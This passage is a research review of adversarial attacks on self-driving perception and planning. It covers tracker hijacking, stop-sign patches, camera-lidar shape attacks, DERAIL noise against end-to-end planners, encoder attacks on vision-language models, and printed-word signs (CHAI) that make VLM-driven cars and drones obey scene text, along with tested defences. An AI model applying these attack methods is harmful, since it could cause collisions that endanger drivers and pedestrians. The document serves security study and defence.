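In practice, the effect depends on whether the picture is compressed again after the attacker adds noise. Evans and colleagues point to social media platforms, which compress nearly everything, but a platform usually does so after a user uploads the picture. If an attacker compressed a photograph, added noise and uploaded it, the platform would then compress it again. To benefit from the order used in the experiment, the attacker needs a service that accepts the file without compressing it again, or access to the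 picture after the last compression.

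## From a missed detection to a wrong manoeuvre, 2019 onward

A driving system built of separate stages rarely acts on a single frame. Its cameras may deliver 30 frames per second, and the stages after the detector combine results from many frames before the car brakes or steers. An attack can therefore fool the detector in most frames without changing what the car does.

### How a tracker filters detections

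The tracker comes right after the detector and keeps a list of the objects around the car. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the most common design. It stores a "track" for each object, with a position and a velocity, and repeats three steps for every new frame:

1. **Predict.** Move each track to where its velocity would have taken the object by now.
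2. **Match.** Pair the tracks with the new detections, favouring pairs whose boxes overlap most.
3. **Update.** Shift each matched track part of the way toward its detection and adjust its velocity. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, determines how far.

The tracker uses two thresholds to keep objects from flickering in and out of its list. It creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H frames in a row, and deletes it only after R frames without a match. One recommended setting is 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. If the detector misses a tracked pedestrian for half a second, the track continues along its predicted path.

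An attack that only hides an object must therefore succeed 60 times in a row to delete an existing track. Jia and colleagues express this as a success rate above 59/60, or 98.3%, which no attack of the time came close to. That rate guarantees a long enough gap in detections however the failures are spaced, but a lower rate can be enough if the successes are consecutive. For example, an attack that works in the first 70 of 100 frames and fails in the rest deletes the track with a success rate of only 70%.

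### Moving the track

Jia and colleagues found an easier way to fool the tracker, called tracker hijacking. In the first attacked frame, a patch on a car makes the detector miss the car's real box and report a false one slightly to the side. The shift is as large as it can be while the tracker still matches the false box to the car's existing track. From this shift, the Kalman filter calculates a false sideways velocity for the track. In the next frames, the attack only has to suppress the real box, so that no detection corrects the track as it drifts away. When the real box returns, it is too far from the track to match.

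The false track can then last for another R frames, and the tracker takes H frames to create a new track for the real car. A parked car may seem to pull out into the road, or a car ahead may seem to leave the lane.

The researchers tested the attack on 20 clips of road video, picked by hand from 100 random ones. Attacking three frames in a row succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car. The hijacking needed two to three frames on average, but one frame was enough in 30% of cases with one filter setting and 50% with another.

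Jia and colleagues digitally altered the video files and counted an attack as successful once the real car no longer matched any track, so no real or simulated vehicle reacted to the error. With the recommended settings, a car ahead would go untracked for only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres. The false track is probably the greater danger, since it lasts two seconds and a planner might brake for it at any point in that time.

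### Stop signs in a simulated drive

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three attacks, one of them a later version of Eykholt's stickers, and stood them at the roadside. They then filmed the signs from a car's path, at distances from 45 to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found them.

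A simulator then dropped the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The rest of the system was a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The car made ten runs in each condition, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common speeds on roads with stop signs.

No attack made the car cross the stop line at any speed where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. Even the attack with the highest success rate against the car's detector, 71.2%, did not.

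The main reason is the distance the car needs to stop:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration).

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) needs 15 metres to stop under firm braking of 6 metres per second squared. If the car is already tracking the sign at that distance, later missed detections hardly matter. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the YOLO v3 detector still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had it in time.

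The 71.2% success rate also overstates the attack's strength. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres, that detector never found an ordinary stop sign either. By the same calculation, an ordinary sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one, in 76.2% of frames against 71.3%. Some of the gap between the attack's success rates against the detector and against the car therefore came from a poor measure of success on the detector.

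### Aiming the attack at the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for the whole system. Like the 3D-printed turtle, the original patterns had to work across many views, and the attackers had sampled all sizes of the sign equally often. A real approach does not produce equal numbers. A sign of width L at distance D appears

s = focal length × L / D

pixels wide. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records four times as many frames per pixel of width around 40 pixels as around 80. The new version samples sizes in these proportions. It also ignores distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector would not find an ordinary sign anyway.

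In the results table, FTE is an attack from 2022, and dashes mark speeds excluded from the comparison because the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign. None of the original attacks listed caused any violations.

| Attack and detector | Success on the detector, original | Success on the detector, redesigned | Violations at 25 mph, redesigned | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
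| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Changing only the sampling raised it by 20 points, and changing only the range of distances raised it by 28. The 10% in the last row required a further change that made the pattern smoother.

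In the last row, the redesigned attack fooled the detector 62% of the time and made the car drive past the sign in every trial at 35 mph. The original stickers fooled the detector more often, 71% of the time, but never made the car do so. The redesigned attack hid the sign in 93% to 100% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, just before the car had to brake. It hardly ever worked between 5 and 15 metres, but by then it was too late to stop.

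The finding that the original attacks caused no violations depends on the details of the car. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with one tracker setting and 50% with another. At that speed and braking rate, the car needs 36 metres to stop. YOLO v5 detected even an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames at that distance, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

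The attacks also affected driving more when the target was a pedestrian than when it was a stop sign. An older attack, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. The stop-sign result therefore does not justify dismissing attacks on detectors in general. In all these attacks, the attacker was assumed to have full knowledge of the detector, and the driving was simulated.

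### Four cars on the market

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested printed attacks on four unnamed car models from 2023 and 2024. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to test. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patterns on two surrogate detectors, using the same three methods. This gave six set-ups per function, or 30 in total, and they drove past each sign three times.

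In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The exceptions both involved one car, which missed the stop sign in all three runs under two of the six set-ups. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. FTE had the best transfer rate in those papers, 89.8%, but did not fool any of the cars.

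The tests took place on the roof of a car park at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its software had far more chances to recognise the sign than it would on a road. This probably made the sign harder to hide. The researchers judged success by what the dashboard displayed, so even the two successful attacks show only that the driver would have lost a warning. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test.

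They then investigated why so many attacks failed. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds. These cars evidently store the sign's location until they pass it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed, because a single successful detection during the approach defeats an attack that hides a sign. The evidence is mixed, since no attack fooled the fourth car, which has no such memory, and two attacks fooled a car that has it.

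### The arithmetic of repeated frames

Suppose a car remembers a sign after a single detection and sees it in 20 frames. An attack that hides the sign must succeed in all 20. If it succeeds 90% of the time, and each frame is independent of the others, its chance is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

A false sign needs only one detection. Even if the detector reports it in just 10% of frames, the chance that the car accepts it is

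1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A weak attack that adds a false object can therefore succeed more often than a strong one that hides a real object. The result is very different if the car needs six detections in a row, as in the tracker described earlier.

| Rule for accepting a sign | Real sign, hidden in 90% of frames, stays hidden | False sign, reported in 10% of frames, gets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 12% | 88% |
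| Six detections in a row | Over 99.9% | About 0.001% |

In both columns the detector reports a sign in a tenth of the frames, so the tracker receives the same evidence whether the sign is real or false. A stricter rule for starting a track keeps out false objects but makes real ones easier to hide. The redesigned stop-sign attacks did not need a 98% success rate because they worked from far away, before a track existed, and only had to prevent a run of detections.

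Wang, Xie and colleagues turned the one-detection rule into two measures. They divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in them. Then

chance of hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m, and

chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

By this measure, the success rate of the sticker attack falls from 56.8% to 6.6% when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. A 2019 method hides a stop sign 45.1% of the time and creates a false one 87.6% of the time. When the noise has to transfer to other models, these rates drop to 12.4% and 64.2%. The researchers did not try false signs on the four cars, so the prediction that false signs are the greater threat has not been tested there.

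These calculations assume that frames are independent, which is doubtful. Consecutive frames have the same light, the same angle and almost the same distance, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, the chance of hiding the sign under the one-detection rule would be 90% instead of 12%, and the chance of a false detection would be 10% instead of 88%. If the frames formed four independent groups of five, with each group succeeding or failing together, the chances would be 66% and 34%.

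The measurements also suggest that frames are not independent. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 almost always worked at 30 metres but never between 5 and 10. On the four cars, each of the 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs, which suggests that the outcome depended mostly on the car and the pattern rather than on chance. The measures allow for different success rates at different distances, but they multiply across periods as if they were independent. The stop-sign simulation also dropped detections independently within each distance band, so it may have produced fewer long gaps than a real approach would.

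### Fooling the camera and the lidar together

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, on the assumption that an attacker cannot fool both at once. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly its shape, so the lidar still detects the object. A laser can add false lidar points, but they don't match anything in the camera image.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors by changing an object's shape, the one property that affects both. They moved points on the surface of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the combined detector no longer found it. Computing gradients for the lidar was difficult because the detector sorts laser points into cells, and a point is either inside or outside a cell. They replaced this abrupt change with a smooth approximation.

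The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded road scenes, across three types of object and the fusion software of two open driving systems. In tests with 3D-printed objects, a real lidar on a car missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature scene the camera and lidar both missed it at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

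These results are much stronger than those for stop signs, partly because the altered shape keeps working as the car approaches. The attack assumes full knowledge of the fusion software, although objects made for one system also fooled others about 75% of the time. The full-size test covered only the lidar, so the study did not show that a real car using both sensors would miss a full-size object.

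Fusion can also fail when an attacker changes only one sensor's data. Many systems accept a lidar box and a camera box as the same object if they overlap enough. Khan and colleagues describe an attack that places false lidar points where they match the camera image, so comparing the two sensors does not reveal the attack. They also simulated combining false lidar points with infrared light aimed at the camera, and the fused system reported the resulting objects with high confidence.

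Evidence on sensor fusion is scarce. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed test attacks on a single sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences and found that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against a system with fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how those attacks would affect cars that compare several sensors.

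### A parked car that seems to pull out

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed pattern painted on a car to produce a false movement like that of tracker hijacking. Earlier physical attacks had to work despite changes in viewing angle, but this one depends on them. As another vehicle drives past, the pattern appears at a different angle in each frame, and that vehicle's detector places the painted car a little farther toward the road each time.

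Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the sideways shifts in three consecutive frames, and s the desired increase from one frame to the next. The attacker looks for the pattern that will

maximise d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − λ·[(d₂ − d₁ − s)² + (d₃ − d₂ − s)²].

The first part rewards large shifts, and the part weighted by λ penalises uneven ones, because a box that jumps about does not look like a moving car. Other terms keep the box's size and confidence close to normal so that the tracker does not reject it.

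Ju and colleagues tested this with three camera-based detectors on 220 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. None of these scenes had been used to compute the pattern. In the two largest categories of scene, the shifts averaged 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres. The prediction stage extrapolated this apparent movement, and the predicted path ended up about three metres off on average. The planner braked hard in 55% of cases with one set of later stages and 62% with another.

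The paper's highest figure, 87.5%, comes from a category of eight scenes, and the attackers computed the pattern on those same eight. They had also selected all the scenes for a suitable position and a large enough change of angle. The pattern hardly transferred between detectors, with a final shift of at most 0.13 metres on a detector it was not made for. Nobody painted a real car. The victim's cameras had already recorded the scenes, so its braking could not affect the later images.

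### What absorbs errors and what passes them on

Each stage filters out some errors but lets others through, and some stages make them larger.

| Stage | Tends to absorb | Tends to pass on or enlarge |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Short gaps and brief false detections | Small shifts that resemble motion |
| Memory of signs | Misses after the first detection | A false sign, even a brief one |
| Fusion | An error in one sensor that the others contradict | An error in all sensors, or in the one that the software trusts most |
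| Prediction | In some systems, errors about objects that barely move | A false velocity, which grows into a false path |
| Planner | Errors far from the car's path | A missing or false object on the path, close enough to require braking |

Persistent errors are the hardest to filter out because they look the same as a correct, stable measurement. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues altered the area around the car ahead in every frame of recorded video. When that car was within 20 metres, the model used by OpenPilot misjudged its distance by an average of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres under random noise. The test measured the model's output, not the driving, but averaging over frames would not remove an error that is in the same direction in every frame.

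According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, sustaining a false prediction for six frames is substantially harder than causing it in one. The object also has to be close to the car, where the detector has more pixels or laser points and is often harder to fool. But a tracker can help the attacker by carrying a false object from farther away. The prediction stage can then place it in the car's path without any false data at close range.

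The same researchers fed errors into a chain of research models to see how far the errors would spread. In one test, they switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". The detector still found the vehicle, but the tracker handled the two classes separately and started a new track for the motorcycle. After half a second it dropped the old track, leaving the prediction stage with too little history to predict where the vehicle would go. The wrong label therefore mattered even if the car avoids both kinds of vehicle. In another test, delaying the lidar data by one second made the fused detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The researchers inserted these errors directly, so the experiments show what would follow from a successful attack but not how easy it would be to carry out.

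Tests on a chain of research models can also mislead, because complete driving systems contain rules that such chains leave out. Earlier attacks had fooled a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise Apollo relies mainly on the lanes. It also smooths an object's path before predicting, and may make no prediction if the object moves too slowly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that an earlier attack, which made a parked car seem about to drive off, would fail in Apollo because of this speed rule. Whether the painted car would get past the same rule depends on how fast it seems to move.

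## Systems in which one learned model goes from image to action, 2023 onward

In a driving system with separate stages, a tracker can discard a brief detection error before it affects braking. An end-to-end planner has no separate list of detected objects for a tracker to correct. It uses one network, trained as a whole, to turn camera images into internal features and those features into a path.

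An end-to-end planner makes the attacker's goal easier to express. Every step from pixel to path usually has a gradient or a close substitute for one, so the attacker can optimise the noise directly for a dangerous path. Someone attacking a detector has to work out which detection errors would cause a crash.

Frequent replanning still gives some protection. A car that makes ten plans a second follows a wrong path for only a tenth of a second before the next plan replaces it, and at 30 mph it travels 1.3 metres in that time.

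### Choosing one path from a fixed set

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four research planners that each start with a fixed set of between 20 and 16,384 candidate paths. A network scores every path using features from the camera images, and the car receives the path with the highest score. No later step uses ordinary geometry to check whether that path would hit something.

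Such a planner is in effect a classifier whose classes are paths. Suppose it gives "slow down behind the car ahead" a score of 5.20 and "keep going at this speed" a score of 5.10. Noise that lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 reverses their order. This small change switches the output to the second path, and the car drives into the vehicle ahead. Averaging the candidate paths would make the output change less abruptly, but averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a path straight into it.

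Let m be the safe path's lead over a dangerous one, and suppose that no score can change by more than L times the change in the features. Noise can then reverse the order only if

size of the change in the features > m / (2L).

Bouzidi and colleagues prove that a change smaller than this cannot cause a switch. They also present a change of this size as enough to cause one, but they do not prove that. The formula therefore describes when a planner is safe, and only experiments can show whether an attack succeeds.

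### The DERAIL attack

The DERAIL attack assumes full knowledge of the planner. The planner chooses the candidate path with the highest score, a step that has no useful gradient, so during optimisation the attack replaces the chosen path with an average of all candidates, weighted by their scores. It then uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to increase the sum of three terms, which reward driving far forward, moving far sideways and braking suddenly. None of the terms uses the positions of other vehicles.

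The noise affected only the front camera, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The table also includes DP-Attacker, an earlier method for attacking robot controllers. It used the same budget but increased the planner's training loss instead. The figures are shares of benchmark scenes.

| Planner | Candidate paths | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, DP-Attacker | Collisions, DERAIL | Left the road, DERAIL |
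|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% | 10.5% |

DERAIL did more damage than DP-Attacker because its objective was more closely aligned with causing a collision. In two recorded drives, its gradients had average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.50 with the direction that makes a collision more likely, while DP-Attacker's averages were close to zero.

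The paper also reports a 100% attack success rate on all four planners, but this figure is much less informative because an attack counts as successful if it lowers the driving score by any amount. In a test on a single drive, a patch of random colours also had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug without changing the collision rate.

Computing the noise takes one to two seconds per frame, which is too slow for a live camera. An attacker could prepare one pattern in advance and add it to every frame. On a smaller set of drives, the single pattern caused collisions in 15% to 45% of scenes, compared with 37% to 54% for noise computed for each frame. The attacker would still need to control the camera feed.

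A patch on the vehicle ahead does not require that access, but it was less effective. Digitally inserted patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and the other planners' rates by one to seven percentage points. The researchers trained each patch on the drive they tested it on, so these figures do not show how well a patch would work on other drives.

### Without access to the planner

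Bouzidi and colleagues also computed a fixed pattern on one planner and tried it on the others. It had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family. The GTRS planners share an image encoder and preprocessing, and the clearest transfers among them lowered driving scores by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these transfers raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%. The percentages match a test of 79 scenes, so the increase is three collisions.

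The weak transfer helps protect a company that keeps its planner secret, but that protection may not last. The researchers used a single surrogate and none of the methods that greatly improved transfer between image classifiers, such as optimising against several models or averaging over resized copies. They suggest trying both next.

### What happens when the car keeps driving

DERAIL's results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives. The planner receives the recorded images and makes one plan. A simulator then moves the car along that plan, while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. The planner never receives an image from the car's new position, so for the planner the test is open-loop, although Bouzidi and colleagues call it closed-loop.

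The collision rates could be too high for a real drive, because the next plan might correct the error or another driver might brake. They could also be too low, because the car might drift into an unfamiliar position and make worse mistakes from there.

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a simulator where each action affects the next image. The agents drove a 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic and chose an action 20 times a second. One attack added false objects to the camera images within an L∞ budget of 4/255 or 8/255. The attacker had no access to the agents' internals, could not query them, and did not alter data from the lidar or other sensors.

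The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7.

| Budget | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| 4/255 | Every frame | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| 4/255 | Every 4th | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| 4/255 | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
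| 8/255 | Every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| 8/255 | Every 4th | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| 8/255 | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |

Transfuser's score of 60 corresponds to one collision with a vehicle, and its score of 5.4 corresponds to five such collisions and running one red light. Altering every eleventh frame, about twice a second, was enough to cause a collision, so frequent replanning does not reliably cancel the effect of a few altered frames.

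The exact scores are less trustworthy. For Transfuser, attacking every fourth frame did far more harm with the smaller budget than with the larger one. Interfuser scored 100 under some settings of another attack that simulated electromagnetic interference, which was better than its score with no attack. All the tests used the same route, and one extra collision changes a score by 40%. The study's largest loss, 99%, came from blurring every frame heavily enough for a person to notice.

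Visible patterns can control a car for much longer. In simulations in *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), patterns on a screen on the back of the vehicle ahead diverted two end-to-end driving models to a destination the attacker chose. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes with each model, even though both kept replanning throughout the drive.

### Random noise and fog

A driving model that copes well with bad weather may still be vulnerable to computed noise. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters that produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written reason for it. They applied random noise, fog, darkness or glare to every camera view from 1,996 recorded drives.

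On unaltered images, the predicted path was on average 2.00 metres from the path the car took. With the mildest random noise, which changes each pixel value by an average of about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the error was 2.01 metres, a statistically insignificant difference. Noise seven times as strong raised the error to 2.30 metres, and dense fog raised it to 2.09 metres.

DERAIL's noise was no larger than the mildest random noise in this test, and it altered only one camera. The two studies used different planners and measures, so they do not give an exact ratio between the effects of random and computed noise. But the contrast fits what researchers have found with classifiers, where random changes mostly cancel out and computed ones add up. A safety test that includes only weather and sensor faults would miss the effect of computed noise.

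Individual paths also changed in ways that the small average errors do not show. Under the mildest noise, the written reason changed in 18.1% of cases. Across all the tests, the paper's measure of path change averaged 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. This measure combines the shifts at all 64 points of the path, so the typical shift per point was about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The paper's threshold for an unsafe change, 5 metres, is likewise only about 0.6 metres per point, which would not in itself take a car across several lanes.

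### Models that see through an encoder

Some newer systems, including Alpamayo R1, build on vision-language models, whose image encoders are like those in the chat assistants described earlier. Noise that changes the encoder's features can therefore affect both what the system writes and the action it chooses.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the encoder, which held 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four small open models they tested. The attack moves the picture's features as far as possible from their original values to cause any wrong description, or toward the features of another picture to cause a chosen one. The attacks on closed commercial assistants also move features toward those of another picture, but they use surrogate encoders.

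With a noise budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the attack changed the meaning of the description in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. It produced the attacker's chosen description much less often, from 2.0% with Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% with Granite-Vision. A small language model judged whether the descriptions matched. In one example, Granite-Vision described a picture of a tank as an ambulance.

These tests measured descriptions, and a wrong description does not always lead to a wrong action. Bouzidi and colleagues similarly attacked the encoders of their planners, pushing the features away from their original values without aiming for a crash. The attack lowered the driving scores of the three GTRS planners by 19% to 23%, but DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%. An attacker can target a model through its encoder, but causing a particular action may also require knowing how the rest of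 the model uses the features.

Vision-language models have also looked unusually robust in some tests. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, trained several of them to recognise signs, vehicles and the direction of a lane. Shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflaged vehicles reduced the accuracy of conventional networks by 33% to 74%, and reduced the accuracy of the vision-language models by less than 8% on average. The attacks had been designed for conventional networks, so the results show that these attacks transfer poorly to vision-language models. Noise can do much more damage when it is computed for the model under attack, as the encoder attack shows.

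Robot arms can use the same kinds of model. DP-Attacker, the 2024 method in the DERAIL comparison, computes camera noise against controllers that generate an arm's movements with a diffusion model. *Eva-VLA* (2025) instead varied physical conditions such as the height of the table and the angle of the light, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj cite failure rates of more than 60%. Those results provide little evidence about the effect of small pixel noise.

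An agent that operates a computer from screenshots also depends on an image encoder, so noise in a picture on a web page could affect what it clicks. The image-scaling attack by Trail of Bits actually caused an unwanted action, but it did so by getting the model to obey text in a picture, not by making it misperceive the picture.

### Printed words instead of noise

A sign with ordinary, legible words can have the same effect on a robot or a car. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed such signs in front of systems built on two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. The attacker can query the model and knows its written instructions but not its parameters. An automated search chooses the wording and also the colours, because the same word can fail in one colour scheme and succeed in another.

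In the three tasks, a driving system had to brake for pedestrians on a crossing, a drone had to land on an empty roof instead of a crowded one, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
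| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

Burbano and colleagues also put printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle and report an attack success rate of at least 87%. They attribute the stronger results on GPT-4o to its better reading. Better reading can make this attack more effective because the model has to interpret the words before it can act on them, whereas a model that sees more as people do should be harder to fool with an altered stop sign.

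Adversarial training against small pixel changes gives no protection here, because the sign is a real object that the camera records accurately. The model wrongly treats words in the scene as instructions. Ignoring all signs would not work for a car, which has to obey some of them.

### Filters, alarms and checks on the action

Filtering the images has helped little. Bouzidi and colleagues tested smoothing, colour changes and random noise as defences against DERAIL. Smoothing cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44% to 27%, but none of the filters made much difference to the GTRS planners. The attack had not been adapted to get past the filters. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested six filters against ordinary noise, fog and darkness, and none gave a statistically significant improvement.

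Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had been trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the attackers did not know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner broke ten earlier detectors by designing attacks to evade them. Sahu and colleagues argue that it would be difficult to adapt sound or electromagnetic interference precisely enough to evade their detector, but that argument does not apply to an attacker who can alter the digital images.

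A change in a model's written reason might also serve as an alarm. Under the mildest random noise, this alarm caught 79% of the path changes that Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted as unsafe, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63%, with false alarms in 27%. The test compared each altered image with a clean copy, which a car on the road does not have. An attacker might find noise that changes the path without changing the reason.

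Bouzidi and colleagues propose, but did not test, a check between the planner and the controls that uses fixed geometric rules to reject a path that would hit something or leave the road. The check needs the positions of obstacles, and if it gets them from the same camera features as the planner, the noise may hide an obstacle from both. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already include learned predictors of collisions and road departures that use those features, yet under attack they still chose paths that led to collisions in 45% and 26% of scenes, respectively. A check that used lidar would at least force the attacker to fool a second sensor.

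Interfuser, which has a safety controller that can restrict its actions, provides the closest thing to a test of this idea. Its lowest score under small noise was 35, compared with 1.1 for Transfuser. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the controller may not explain the whole gap. The controller also had a drawback, because even with no attack, Interfuser made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

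A check on the action does not depend on why the planner chose a path, so it could stop a car from driving into pedestrians whether noise or a printed word had caused the error. It would not stop a drone from following the wrong car, because that flight can be safe. It also might not protect the passengers in the cars that Sun and colleagues diverted, which ran no red lights in the seven cases tested and mostly drove smoothly. To catch such an attack, a system would have to compare its movements with its intended route, using maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors as well as the cameras.
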